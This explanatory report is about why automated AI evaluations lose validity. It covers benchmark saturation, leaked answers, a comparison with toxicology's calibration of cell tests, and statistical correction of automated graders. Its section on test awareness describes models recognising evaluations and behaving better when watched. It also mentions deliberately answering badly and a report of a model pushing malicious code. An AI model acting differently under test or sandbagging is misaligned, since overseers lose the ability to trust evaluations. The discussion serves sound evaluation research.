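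The framework therefore no longer requires automated tests for persuasion before a release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported results from its manipulation experiments in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's criteria also require that tests closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can find out within days whether a model changes thousands of people's opinions, but no such experiment can show whether those changes would add up to a disaster on the scale OpenAI has in mind.

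## How an automated test loses validity as models improve

An automated test that tracks its target well for today's models may not do so for next year's. This loss of validity is easy to miss because the test's scores still look as precise as before. It has several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, harder questions help when models answer nearly every question correctly, but not when the answers end up in the training data.

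### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that METR later checked with maintainers. In February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

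At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the problem descriptions had left out.

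About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, were flawed. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could honestly earn would be about 84 percent. The best model, at 80.9 percent, would then be about three points below the ceiling, although its score seemed to leave 19 points for improvement. METR's maintainers had found far fewer wrongly rejected patches, but they judged whether a patch was good enough to merge, which is a stricter standard than whether it works.

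As scores approach the maximum, a test hides progress because the same gain in ability adds fewer points. Suppose a new model has twice the old model's odds of answering each question correctly. If the old model scored 50 percent, the new one will score 67 percent, but if the old model scored 97 percent, the new one will score only 98.5 percent. On a 300-question exam, the second gain is four or five questions, which could easily be luck.

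Answers had also leaked into training data, because the problems come from public software projects that many AI developers train their models on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning cited the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

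Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, so nobody could tell how much of the rise came from better programming and how much from remembering leaked answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers would tend to cause false alarms, while a scorer that rejects correct work could hide a real danger.

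### Aiming for the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Companies usually want high scores on coding benchmarks but may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. SecureBio finds it easy to imagine a company suppressing a model's score on such a test while the underlying ability keeps growing, though it gives no example of this.

The same thing could happen without bad faith when researchers use the WMDP questions to check whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge. A model that knows the tested facts normally knows many related ones too, so its score is also evidence about knowledge the questions don't cover. But if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the WMDP score falls, the model may lose the tested facts and keep the related ones. The low score would then be much weaker evidence of safety than the same score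 from a model without such training.

### Tests that the model recognises

Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96 percent of cases in an AISI test. However, a model can consider this possibility without acting on it.

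Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where models acted on their awareness of being tested. In 43 percent of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

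That effect can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations it takes to be real and in 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave 7.3 percent of the time. If its successor recognises 90 percent, they will see only 1.9 percent. The newer model would look nearly four times as safe, even though it behaved no better in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in testing. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the models knew they were being evaluated.

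Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem. Recognising a virology exam doesn't give a model more knowledge of virology, but the model could deliberately answer badly. Test awareness therefore casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones.

### Graders and obstacles that stay the same

Automated graders can also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. BLEU, a measure of translation quality from 2002, counts how many short sequences of words in a machine's translation also appear in a human's. When machines translate badly, most differences from the human version are mistakes, but as they improve, more of the differences are equally good wordings, which still lower the score.

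BLEU has also been biased against some kinds of system. Its scores agreed poorly with human judgments of English and German translations for most of the period from 2006 to 2012. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest this may be because some strong systems of the time followed explicit language rules, which tended to lower their BLEU scores. Agreement was high again in the years when most systems were neural networks. A proxy's validity can therefore fall or recover when developers change how they build their systems, even if the proxy stays the same.

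A language model used as a grader has a similar weakness. If it lacks knowledge that the graded model has, it may mark correct answers wrong and miss errors. Such a grader can save only a limited amount of expert work.

A test that grades every answer correctly can still lose validity if the obstacle it measures is no longer the main one. In 2025, bad advice held back many novices in Active Site's trial, so a test of how well models plan DNA assembly would have measured an important obstacle. Once every leading model passes such a test, further success depends on things it doesn't cover, such as whether a novice can do the work by hand.

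The effect of AI can also jump while scores rise smoothly. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, which became widely used as soon as they were good enough for many real tasks. It thinks it may be impossible to predict where such thresholds lie in biology. A model that scores a few points higher on a biology exam could therefore help novices barely more than before, or far more.

### Why correlations shrink among the best models

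A test can seem to lose validity even when nothing about it has changed. Suppose that, across all models, old and new, a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with its target. The proxy then accounts for 64% of the variance in the target (0.8 squared), and other factors account for the remaining 36%.

Now take only the leading models, and suppose that their scores vary 0.3 times as much (measured by the standard deviation). The variation that the proxy accounts for shrinks by a factor of 0.3², to 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.058. The rest stays at 0.36, so the correlation is

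√(0.058 / (0.058 + 0.36)) = 0.37.

If scores and results follow a normal distribution, then for two models chosen at random from the full group, the one with the higher score will also be higher on the target about 80 percent of the time. Among the leading models, this falls to about 62 percent, which is not much better than chance.

The relationship between score and target is the same in both groups, though, so a developer who uses the score to estimate how much a model helps novices will make errors of the same typical size as before. The score has become unreliable only for judging which leading model is more dangerous. In genuine decay, a given score starts to correspond to a different result, or the results scatter more widely around the prediction. Researchers who look only at the correlation can't tell decay from this range effect.

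Machine translation is a well-documented case because its researchers compare automated metrics with human ratings every year. In 2019, the leading metrics generally agreed well with the human ratings. But for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the researchers limited the comparison to better systems. When they compared only the best four, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so the metrics seemed to fail on good translations.

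Mathur and colleagues checked this by computing correlations within groups of four or eight systems, from the worst to the best. The correlations were unstable at every level of quality, with no consistent drop at the top. In German-to-English translation, the correlation between BLEU scores and human ratings was close to 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and close to −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. This is probably because systems in a small group are often too similar to rank reliably, whether they are good or bad.

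A few very bad systems can have the opposite effect and make a metric look better than it is. These are correlations with human ratings for translation from English, with and without two unusually poor systems in each case:

| Metric and language | All systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU, Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, German | 0.92 | −0.01 |

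YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text, was of no use for judging the other 20 German translation systems. Similarly, a biology exam validated on a mixture of new models and very weak old ones could be of no use for judging the new models.

Most papers at the time reported improvements of one or two BLEU points. According to Mathur and colleagues, human judges confirmed a difference of that size only about half the time. Even when two systems differed by three to five points, people judged them similar in quality about a quarter of the time. Averaging several metrics would not have solved the problem, because more than half of each main metric's errors were common to all five. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating correlations, replacing BLEU with better metrics, and having people check any conclusion that rests on a small difference.

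### How to detect decay

One way to check whether an old test is still valid is to run it and its replacement on the same models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that Astra scored about 61 percent on both the Virology Capabilities Test and a new version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. If Astra had owed much of its original score to shortcuts, it would probably have done worse on the new version. This is good evidence that the old test still measures knowledge, provided that the two versions are about equally difficult.

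Overlapping tests also let developers keep a continuous record of progress when they retire an exam. But small differences between successive tests can add up. If each new test has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before and their errors are independent, the fourth replacement will have a correlation of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, with the original. An overlap also can't reveal a fault that both tests share.

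Test designers can detect leaks by keeping some questions private. If a model scores 80 percent on the public questions and 65 percent on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the public answers. OpenAI used a similar idea when it tested Astra on security flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. But outsiders can't check the quality of secret questions, although SecureBio suggests sharing them privately with independent auditors.

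People have to recheck the results to find a bad grader or an obstacle that no longer matters, because keeping the questions private doesn't expose either problem. OpenAI's engineers reviewed problems that a model had often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. To find tests that are too lenient, reviewers also have to look at successes, as METR's maintainers did.

To find out whether test scores still predict what novices achieve, researchers would have to repeat a human study with newer models and check whether the earlier relationship between the two still holds. They should include some weaker models, because a study of only the leading ones could produce a low correlation simply because their scores fall in a narrow range.

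### Why few people maintain their benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Only one regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it, treating the updates as recurring work and estimating an expiry date for each set of questions. The other four had made no updates and planned none.

They knew that benchmarks go out of date, but said that updates took too much time and money and brought too little reward. One had meant to keep improving a benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that was hard to get. The interviewees in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for safety decisions. Their companies used internal tests, which they kept revising in response to user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.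 Outsiders rarely see these tests, so the benchmarks that the public can inspect may get the least attention.

Li and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed way to announce that a benchmark is no longer valid, whereas software has version numbers and warnings for outdated releases. They suggest that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information on who uses each benchmark and pass it on to the benchmark's developers.

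Five interviews, mostly arranged through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common neglect is. The benchmarks also covered subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. Tests of dangerous abilities may be better maintained because companies use them in release decisions. For example, SecureBio has revised its virology exam, and OpenAI has replaced several of its biology tests.

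### What a saturated test can still show

Developers often drop a test once the best models approach the maximum score, but SecureBio argues that such a test can still be meaningful. A near-perfect score on a sound test shows that a model has the knowledge being tested, so a developer can no longer assume the model is safe because it lacks that knowledge. For a risk assessment, establishing this may matter more than knowing which of two leading models is slightly better.

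The exam can also still separate the leading models from weaker ones. If a new downloadable model scores 40 percent where the best commercial models score 97, it probably lacks some knowledge they have. Once a downloadable model also scores 97 percent, people without access to the commercial models will have an alternative with the same knowledge.

A saturated test is also useful for catching problems in testing. On a 300-question exam, a model that should score 97 percent will usually land within two points of that. If its successor scores 85 percent, the testers should suspect that they set it up badly, or that it refused questions or deliberately answered wrongly. A harder exam would be less useful for this because nobody would know what score to expect.

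## How toxicologists calibrate cell tests against animal and human data

Toxicologists had to choose between cheap and costly tests long before AI developers did. About 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are registered around the world, and fewer than half of those on several representative lists have standard toxicity data (Harrill, 2023, *Development of a New Transcriptomics-Based Assessment Product for Data Poor Chemicals*). The main test for long-term harm requires dosing rodents for two years. A full set of tests for one pesticide can cost $8 million to $16 million (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*).

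Researchers can't deliberately poison people to find out what a chemical does, so for most chemicals the gold standard is animal studies, which are themselves a proxy for harm to people. Since the late 2000s, toxicologists have been checking much cheaper cell tests against these studies.

### From a plate of cells to a human dose

Tox21 and ToxCast are US government programmes in which robots test chemicals on cells and proteins. ToxCast's first phase ran 309 chemicals, mostly pesticides, through 467 assays, which are laboratory tests that each measure one effect (Judson, Houck and colleagues, 2009, *In Vitro Screening of Environmental Chemicals for Targeted Testing Prioritization*). By 2021 ToxCast had nearly 1,400 measurements per chemical (Beal, Gagne and colleagues, 2021, *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories*). Tox21 tested about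 10,000 chemicals three times each, at 15 concentrations.

In a typical assay, a robot adds a chemical at a range of concentrations to small wells of cells. The cells may be engineered to glow when a particular receptor becomes active, so an instrument can measure the response as light. Software then fits a curve to the results, usually of the form

response = *T* / (1 + (*A*/*c*)^*h*),

where *c* is the concentration, *T* the largest response, *h* the steepness of the curve and *A* the concentration that produces half the largest response. The software also fits a flat line. If the flat line describes the data better, the chemical counts as inactive.

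A concentration in a well is not yet a dose that a person might swallow. To convert it, scientists measure how fast liver cells break the chemical down and how much of it sticks to proteins in blood, and they estimate how much the kidneys remove. From these figures they calculate *C*, the steady concentration in the blood of someone who takes in 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight every day. Thomas (2012), in *Incorporating New Technologies into Toxicity Testing and Risk Assessment*, gives the equivalent daily dose as

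dose = *A* / *C*.

If cells respond at 6 micromolar and a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram per day produces a blood concentration (*C*) of 3 micromolar, then a dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram per day would produce the concentration at which cells respond. As a precaution, Thomas takes *C* from the upper end of the estimated range, which represents people whose bodies clear the chemical slowly.

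The last step is to divide this dose by the amount people are exposed to. A ratio of 10,000 is reassuring, and a ratio near 1 means the chemical needs attention soon. The ratio is only as reliable as the curves used to calculate it. *Advancing understanding of human variability through toxicokinetic modeling, in vitro-in vivo extrapolation* warns against using potency figures from these programmes without reviewing the underlying data.

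### Eighteen tests of one receptor

The best-known success concerns chemicals that imitate the hormone oestrogen. *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, Judson and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that combines 18 assays measuring different steps in the cell's response, from a chemical attaching to the oestrogen receptor to the cells multiplying. The model scores each chemical from 0 (no activity) to about 1 (as active as the natural hormone).

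The assays use different technologies, which helps to expose false signals. A chemical that glows by itself can cause a false reading in an assay that measures light, but it won't displace a radioactive hormone from the receptor. A chemical that really activates the receptor should affect most of the assays. *Integrated Model of Chemical Perturbations of a Biological Pathway* (2015) describes how the model uses these patterns to separate real activity from interference. Browne and colleagues tried giving some assays more weight than others, but the scores hardly changed, so they kept the weights equal.

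They checked the model against several sets of chemicals. In the animal test, researchers dose young rodents, or rodents without ovaries, for a few days and then weigh the uterus, which grows in response to oestrogen. The 81 percent figure below replaces the original 84 percent, which Browne, Judson and colleagues (2017), in *Correction to Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model*, traced to a rounding error.

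| Chemicals used for the check | Accuracy | Accuracy without inconclusive scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with consistent results in older cell tests | 93% | 95% |
| 43 with consistent results in at least two animal studies | 86% | 95% |
| 103 with at least one suitable animal study | 81% | 85% |
| 49 pesticide chemicals already screened for EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency | 84% | 100% |

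The perfect score in the last row is the least informative because none of the 49 chemicals was clearly active. A model that classified every chemical as inactive would also have scored 100 percent. The 43 chemicals with consistent animal results are a better check because 30 of them were active. The model detected 29 of those 30 and missed D4, a volatile silicone compound that may have evaporated from the wells.

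Accuracy was lower for the 103 chemicals, which included some with conflicting animal results or only one study. Chemicals with consistent results may also be easier to classify, since many of the 43 are powerful hormones or drugs. Researchers who validate a cheap test only on clear cases will probably overestimate how well it works on the rest.

### Why early ToxCast data predicted animal harm poorly

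Activating one receptor is a much narrower outcome than developing a liver tumour, which can have many causes. Thomas's team used results from the first phase of ToxCast to try to predict 60 kinds of harm seen in animals. They tried 84 combinations of statistical methods, so that one badly chosen method could not explain a poor result. Each time, they fitted a model to four fifths of the chemicals and tested it on the remaining fifth.

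The assays predicted harm no better than a description of each chemical's structure, which takes almost no computation to produce. Combining the two did not significantly improve the predictions. Converting the concentrations into rat doses did not help either.

Earlier ToxCast studies had reported better results, with accuracies of 71 and 74 percent for predicting harm to development and reproduction, where guessing would give 50 percent. But the researchers had selected promising assays before fitting their models. If the chemicals later used for testing also influence that selection, the test is no longer independent. Even if none of 467 assays were related to a disease, about 23 would appear to be at the 5 percent significance level. Thomas found that without such selection, a standard measure of predictive performance was typically about 10 percent lower.

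Assays did better when they measured almost the same thing as the animal study. Chemicals that bound to a rat nerve enzyme in the laboratory had 87 times the odds of blocking that enzyme in live rats. For liver tumours in mice, one of the strongest associations was with binding to a guinea pig opioid receptor, which looks more like chance than a biological link. The oestrogen model probably succeeded, like the nerve enzyme assay, because the cheap test and the reference shared a known mechanism.

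### Aiming for a cautious dose

Regulators may only need a dose low enough to be safe, even if they don't know which disease a chemical causes. Cell tests are better at estimating such a dose than at identifying the disease. For each of 59 chemicals, Thomas compared the dose from the most sensitive assay with the lowest dose that had an effect in rats. The assay dose was lower for about 94 percent of the chemicals, and the two doses typically differed by a factor of 66.

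*Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate* (2019) extended the comparison to 448 chemicals. For 89 percent of them, the dose from cell tests was lower than the one from traditional studies. For most of the 48 exceptions, the two doses were within a factor of 10 of each other.

A cautious estimate is useful only if it still clears some chemicals, because anyone could get lower estimates by setting every safe dose at almost zero. The cell-based doses met this requirement. In 90 percent of cases they were higher, and so less restrictive, than the generic limits that regulators can apply to chemicals without data. Estimated human exposure exceeded the cell-based dose for only 11 chemicals, so regulators could concentrate on those.

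Chemicals with structures typical of organophosphate and carbamate insecticides were overrepresented among the exceptions. One likely reason is that many organophosphates become potent only after the liver has altered them, which most cells in these assays cannot do. An average error would not have revealed this weakness, but toxicologists who know about it can stop relying on cell tests for such chemicals.

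### When animal studies disagree with each other

Even a perfect cell test would disagree with many animal studies, because animal studies disagree with one another. Among chemicals that researchers had put through the uterus test more than once, 26 percent had both positive and negative results. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, caused uterine growth at 4 milligrams per kilogram per day in one study but not at 1,000 in another, even though both research teams injected it into young rats.

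Some other tests are even less consistent. Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, reviewed how often repeated studies agree. In the standard rabbit eye test, a chemical rated harmless got the same rating again 94 percent of the time, but one rated mildly irritating got the same rating again only 16 percent of the time. Studies of whether repeated dosing damages particular organs agreed 69 percent of the time on average.

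A short calculation shows how this limits a proxy. Suppose an animal study correctly classifies a chemical 85 percent of the time, and errors in different studies are independent. Two studies of the same chemical will then agree

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745,

or about 74 percent of the time, the figure for the uterus test. A cell test that was always right would agree with a single study 85 percent of the time, and would appear to be wrong in the other 15 percent. The oestrogen model's 81 percent is therefore more impressive than it looks. The true ceiling is probably somewhat above 85 percent, because some chemicals had many more than two studies, which gave them more chances to produce a conflicting result.

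There is a similar ceiling for predicting doses. Paul Friedman (2020), in *Quantitative variability in repeat dose toxicity studies*, separated the variation in harmful doses into a part explained by the chemical and the design of the study, and a part left unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the total variance was about 0.75 to 1 and the unexplained variance 0.2 to 0.4. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, the largest share of the variation that any model could explain is

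1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

Paul Friedman puts the maximum between 55 and 73 percent. If an animal study found harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, even a very good model could only be expected to predict a value between 1 and 100.

This ceiling limits how well a cell test can match animal results, but not how well it can predict harm to people. Twelve drug companies pooled their records on 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people. Studies in rodents and other animals together had shown harm in the same organ for 71 percent of the toxic effects, but rodent studies alone for only 43 percent. A cell test that reproduced the rodent results exactly would have missed the other 57 percent. The survey covered only drugs that harmed people, so it can't show how often animal studies give false alarms.

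A test on human cells could predict human harm better than an animal study does, yet look worse when judged against that study. Karmaus and colleagues describe one comparison that used the doses at which various drugs are known to harm people. To protect people from 95 percent of the drugs, researchers had to divide the doses from rodent studies by at least 100, but those from human-based methods by only 10. The human-based methods needed a smaller safety margin because their doses were consistently lower to begin with, so they aren't necessarily more precise.

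### What regulators accept

Regulators rely on cell tests most when the decision is narrow or preliminary. In 2015 EPA began accepting the oestrogen model's results for 1,812 chemicals in place of three screening tests, including the uterus test. About 7 percent of the chemicals scored as active, 15 percent were inconclusive, and the rest showed no sign of activity. The inconclusive ones still need further data. The European Union's *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* also includes the model in its strategy for investigating oestrogen activity.

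Health Canada's *Science approach document* proposes using doses from cell tests as a protective substitute when a chemical has no traditional data. The agency intends the method for setting priorities and first assessments, and checked it on 46 chemicals it had already assessed.

EPA's compromise for setting a long-term safe dose still uses animals. In the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), researchers dose rats for five days and measure gene activity in at least a dozen organs. They estimate the highest dose that causes no coordinated change in gene activity, convert it to a human dose and divide by 300. The 300 combines factors of 10 for differences between people, 3 for differences between rats and people, and 10 for missing data. Harrill reports that the method's results typically differed from those of long-term studies by about as much as those studies differed from each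 other.

EPA limits ETAP to chemicals without suitable traditional studies. According to Harrill, ETAP costs about $200,000 and takes six months, while the traditional route costs $4 million and takes more than eight years. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* (updated July 2025) reports that the quicker method was the better option in most scenarios once the agency counted the cost of delay.

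Animal studies are still the benchmark. US chemicals law asks for new methods that provide information of "equivalent or better scientific quality and relevance". In March 2026, Karmaus and colleagues wrote that developers of new methods often still had to meet that standard. They argued that regulators should first measure how repeatable animal studies are, because it makes little sense to require a replacement to be more precise than the original.

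### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Because bisphenol A is the same substance it was decades ago, toxicologists can test it in a new assay and compare the result with animal studies done then, which adds to their stock of paired results. AI companies update and withdraw models, and a human trial of a withdrawn model can't be paired with any test invented later. Downloadable models are an exception, because anyone can keep an unchanged copy.

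Chemicals also can't memorise an assay's answers or behave differently when they are being tested. A manufacturer could still weaken the tests by discarding every candidate that an assay flags, which would leave safe chemicals and any harmful ones the assay can't detect. But the manufacturer would be choosing among different chemicals, whereas an AI developer can train the same model until its score changes.

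Toxicologists also have many more cases with both kinds of result to compare than AI researchers do. They found the problem with organophosphates because they could compare 448 chemicals and look for a pattern among 48 exceptions. AI researchers have run only a few human uplift trials, with different tasks and participants, so a single surprising result could be due to chance or to a blind spot in the automated tests.

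A new chemical usually resembles some that toxicologists have already tested, and they try to define the range of structures for which an assay works. A leading AI model is usually more capable than every model in earlier trials. Even with hundreds of those trials, predicting its effect would be more like using an assay on a new family of chemicals, for which nobody knows whether the results still predict toxicity.

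The cautious approach doesn't transfer easily to AI either. Toxicologists can take the dose from the most sensitive of hundreds of assays and still clear most chemicals, because most people's exposure is far below that dose. If an AI developer likewise relied on the most alarming of its automated scores, it would flag all the leading models, because they already exceed several thresholds for biological risk. The rule would be more useful for smaller models, which may still fall well below every threshold.

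AI researchers also have no equivalent of the conversion from concentration to dose. Toxicologists can calculate how much of a chemical reaches the blood because they can measure what the liver and kidneys do to it. There is not yet a way to calculate how much of a model's knowledge a novice can put into practice, and the counts from the Active Site notebooks are only a start.

Some of the toxicologists' methods would still work for AI. Researchers could measure the effect of several downloadable models, from weak to strong, on novices in a single trial. They could then try any new automated test on those models, as toxicologists do with reference chemicals. The set would need both models that help novices and models that don't, or it would have the same weakness as EPA's 49 inactive chemicals. Browne and colleagues used reference chemicals because the traditional way to validate a test,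 having several laboratories repeat it, takes 7 to 10 years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

Researchers would also need to know how reliable the trials are. Suppose the true uplift varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and about 12 percent of people succeed at the task. A trial with 77 people per group, about the size of Active Site's, has a standard error of about 5.2 points. The largest share of the variation in trial results that any automated test could explain is then

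5² / (5² + 5.2²) = 0.48,

which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. With 250 people per group, the share rises to 0.75 and the correlation to 0.86. These ceilings allow only for chance differences between participants, and differences between laboratories would lower them further. If an automated test already had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with trials of the smaller size, a better test would hardly improve the match, and the money would be better spent on larger trials.

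## Correcting many automated grades with a few expert grades

Toxicologists calibrate a cell test on hundreds of chemicals so that they can rely on it for new ones. An AI developer who only wants to know how one model performs can use a simpler method. An automated grader scores thousands of the model's replies, experts grade a small random sample, and the developer uses the expert grades to correct the grader's average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the grader.

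### How the correction works

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary system that answers questions acceptably 73.3 percent of the time. If people grade 100 answers, the 95 percent interval runs from about 65 to 82 percent. An automated grader can mark 5,000 answers and give a much narrower interval, but this grader is slightly too strict, so its interval centres on 70 percent and almost certainly excludes the true figure.

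Prediction-powered inference corrects this in four steps:

1. The automated grader scores every reply.
2. Experts grade a random sample of the same replies.
3. The developer calculates how far the grader's average on the sample is from the experts' average.
4. The developer subtracts that error from the grader's average on the remaining replies.

The grader in the earlier example catches 90 percent of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If 2 percent of a model's replies are dangerous, the grader flags about 11.6 percent of all replies. Suppose experts grade 100 of 5,000 replies and find two dangerous ones, while the grader flags 12 of the same 100. The grader's average error on this sample is 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 11.6 − 10 = 1.6 percent.

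Later versions add a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate depends on the grader:

estimate = *E* + λ × (*R* − *S*).

Here *E* is the experts' average on the sample, *S* is the grader's average on the sample, and *R* is the grader's average on the replies that experts did not grade. Setting λ to 1 gives the result above (2 + 11.6 − 12 = 1.6), and setting it to 0 ignores the grader.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is very inaccurate. Because the sample is random, *R* and *S* are equal on average, so the term in brackets averages zero. The grader only helps to correct for chance differences between the sample and the rest. In the example, it flagged a slightly larger share of replies in the sample than in the rest. This suggests that the sample contained slightly more dangerous replies than expected, so the estimate moves down.

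### What 100 expert grades are worth

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much expert effort this saves. Let *n* be the number of replies that experts grade, *N* the number that only the automated grader scores, *σ*² the variance of the expert grades, and *ρ* the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

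(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)).

An average of *m* expert grades with no automated ones has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of expert grades that would be equally precise:

*m* = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)).

If the grader scores 5,000 replies and experts also grade 100 of them, then *n* is 100, *N* is 4,900, and the last fraction is 0.98.

| Correlation with experts | Calculation | Equivalent number of expert grades |
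|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 / (1 − 0.09 × 0.98) | 110 |
| 0.7 | 100 / (1 − 0.49 × 0.98) | 192 |
| 0.9 | 100 / (1 − 0.81 × 0.98) | 485 |

Scoring more replies automatically would barely help. With a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of automated grades combined with the 100 expert grades would give an estimate only as precise as one from 196 expert grades alone.

A grader can be accurate and still correlate weakly with expert grades if dangerous replies are rare. The grader in the example is right about 90 percent of replies, but most of its flags are false alarms, so its correlation is only 0.35. Combining its grades with the 100 expert grades then gives an estimate about as precise as 114 expert grades alone would. If half of the replies were dangerous, the same grader would have a correlation of 0.8, and the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 268 expert grades.

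The best weight λ for this grader is about 0.15. With a weight of 1, as in the original four steps, the 100 expert grades would be worth only about 21, so the developer would do much better to ignore the grader.

Nobody knows the best weight in advance. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes a method that goes through the expert grades one at a time and adjusts the weight as evidence about the automated grader accumulates. In a simulation with automated graders that were right 99, 90 and 70 percent of the time, the weight settled near 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The method tests whether a model's error rate is below a chosen limit and controls the chance of wrongly passing the model, even when there are few expert grades.

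Many other versions are only approximately valid, and the approximation can be poor in small samples. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports simulations with 20 expert grades. In these, a standard test meant to give false positives 5 percent of the time gave them up to 12.3 percent of the time. A test that repeatedly flips the signs of the data at random stayed close to 5 percent.

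Developers can also use the formula to plan a study. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of expert grades needed falls by about *ρ*², or 49 percent for a correlation of 0.7. For example, a developer might want to detect a 10-point difference between a model's pass rate and a threshold of 50 percent, with a 5 percent false-positive risk and 80 percent power. This would take 197 expert grades alone, or 103 if an automated grader with a correlation of 0.7 scored another 4,900 replies. The developer has to guess the correlation or measure it in a pilot, and if the guess is too high, the study will be too small.

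### Choosing which replies experts grade

Experts who grade a random sample spend much of their time on replies that the automated grader grades well. They can instead grade more of the replies where it is likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer weights each expert correction in inverse proportion to the reply's chance of selection. For example, if a reply had a one-in-ten chance of selection, its correction counts ten times.

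In the example with 5,000 replies, the grader would flag about 580, of which 90 are dangerous. The other 4,420 include ten dangerous replies that it missed. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 12 flagged replies. Combined with the automated grades, expert grades for that sample would estimate the rate of dangerous replies as precisely as about 114 randomly sampled expert grades would alone. If experts instead graded 50 replies from each group, the equivalent number would be about 276.

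This gain is less useful for safety than it looks, because a sample of 50 unflagged replies would contain none of the ten missed dangers 89 percent of the time. The estimate would usually leave them out and occasionally greatly overstate their number. It would be right on average, but the usual confidence interval would be unreliable. A developer worried about missed dangers might therefore ask experts to grade more unflagged replies than the formula recommends.

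Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also consider how to divide a budget between cheap and costly graders. If experts grade a random sample, the best share of replies to send them is

√[(*a*/*e*) × *M*/(*V* − *M*)],

where *a* and *e* are the costs of an automated and an expert grade, *M* is the grader's mean squared error compared with the experts, and *V* is the variance of the expert grades. Suppose that *M* is half of *V*. If an automated grade costs a thousandth as much as an expert grade, experts should see about 3 percent of the replies. If it costs a tenth as much, they should see about 32 percent. Once *M* comes close to *V*, the automated grader is no longer worth using in this method.

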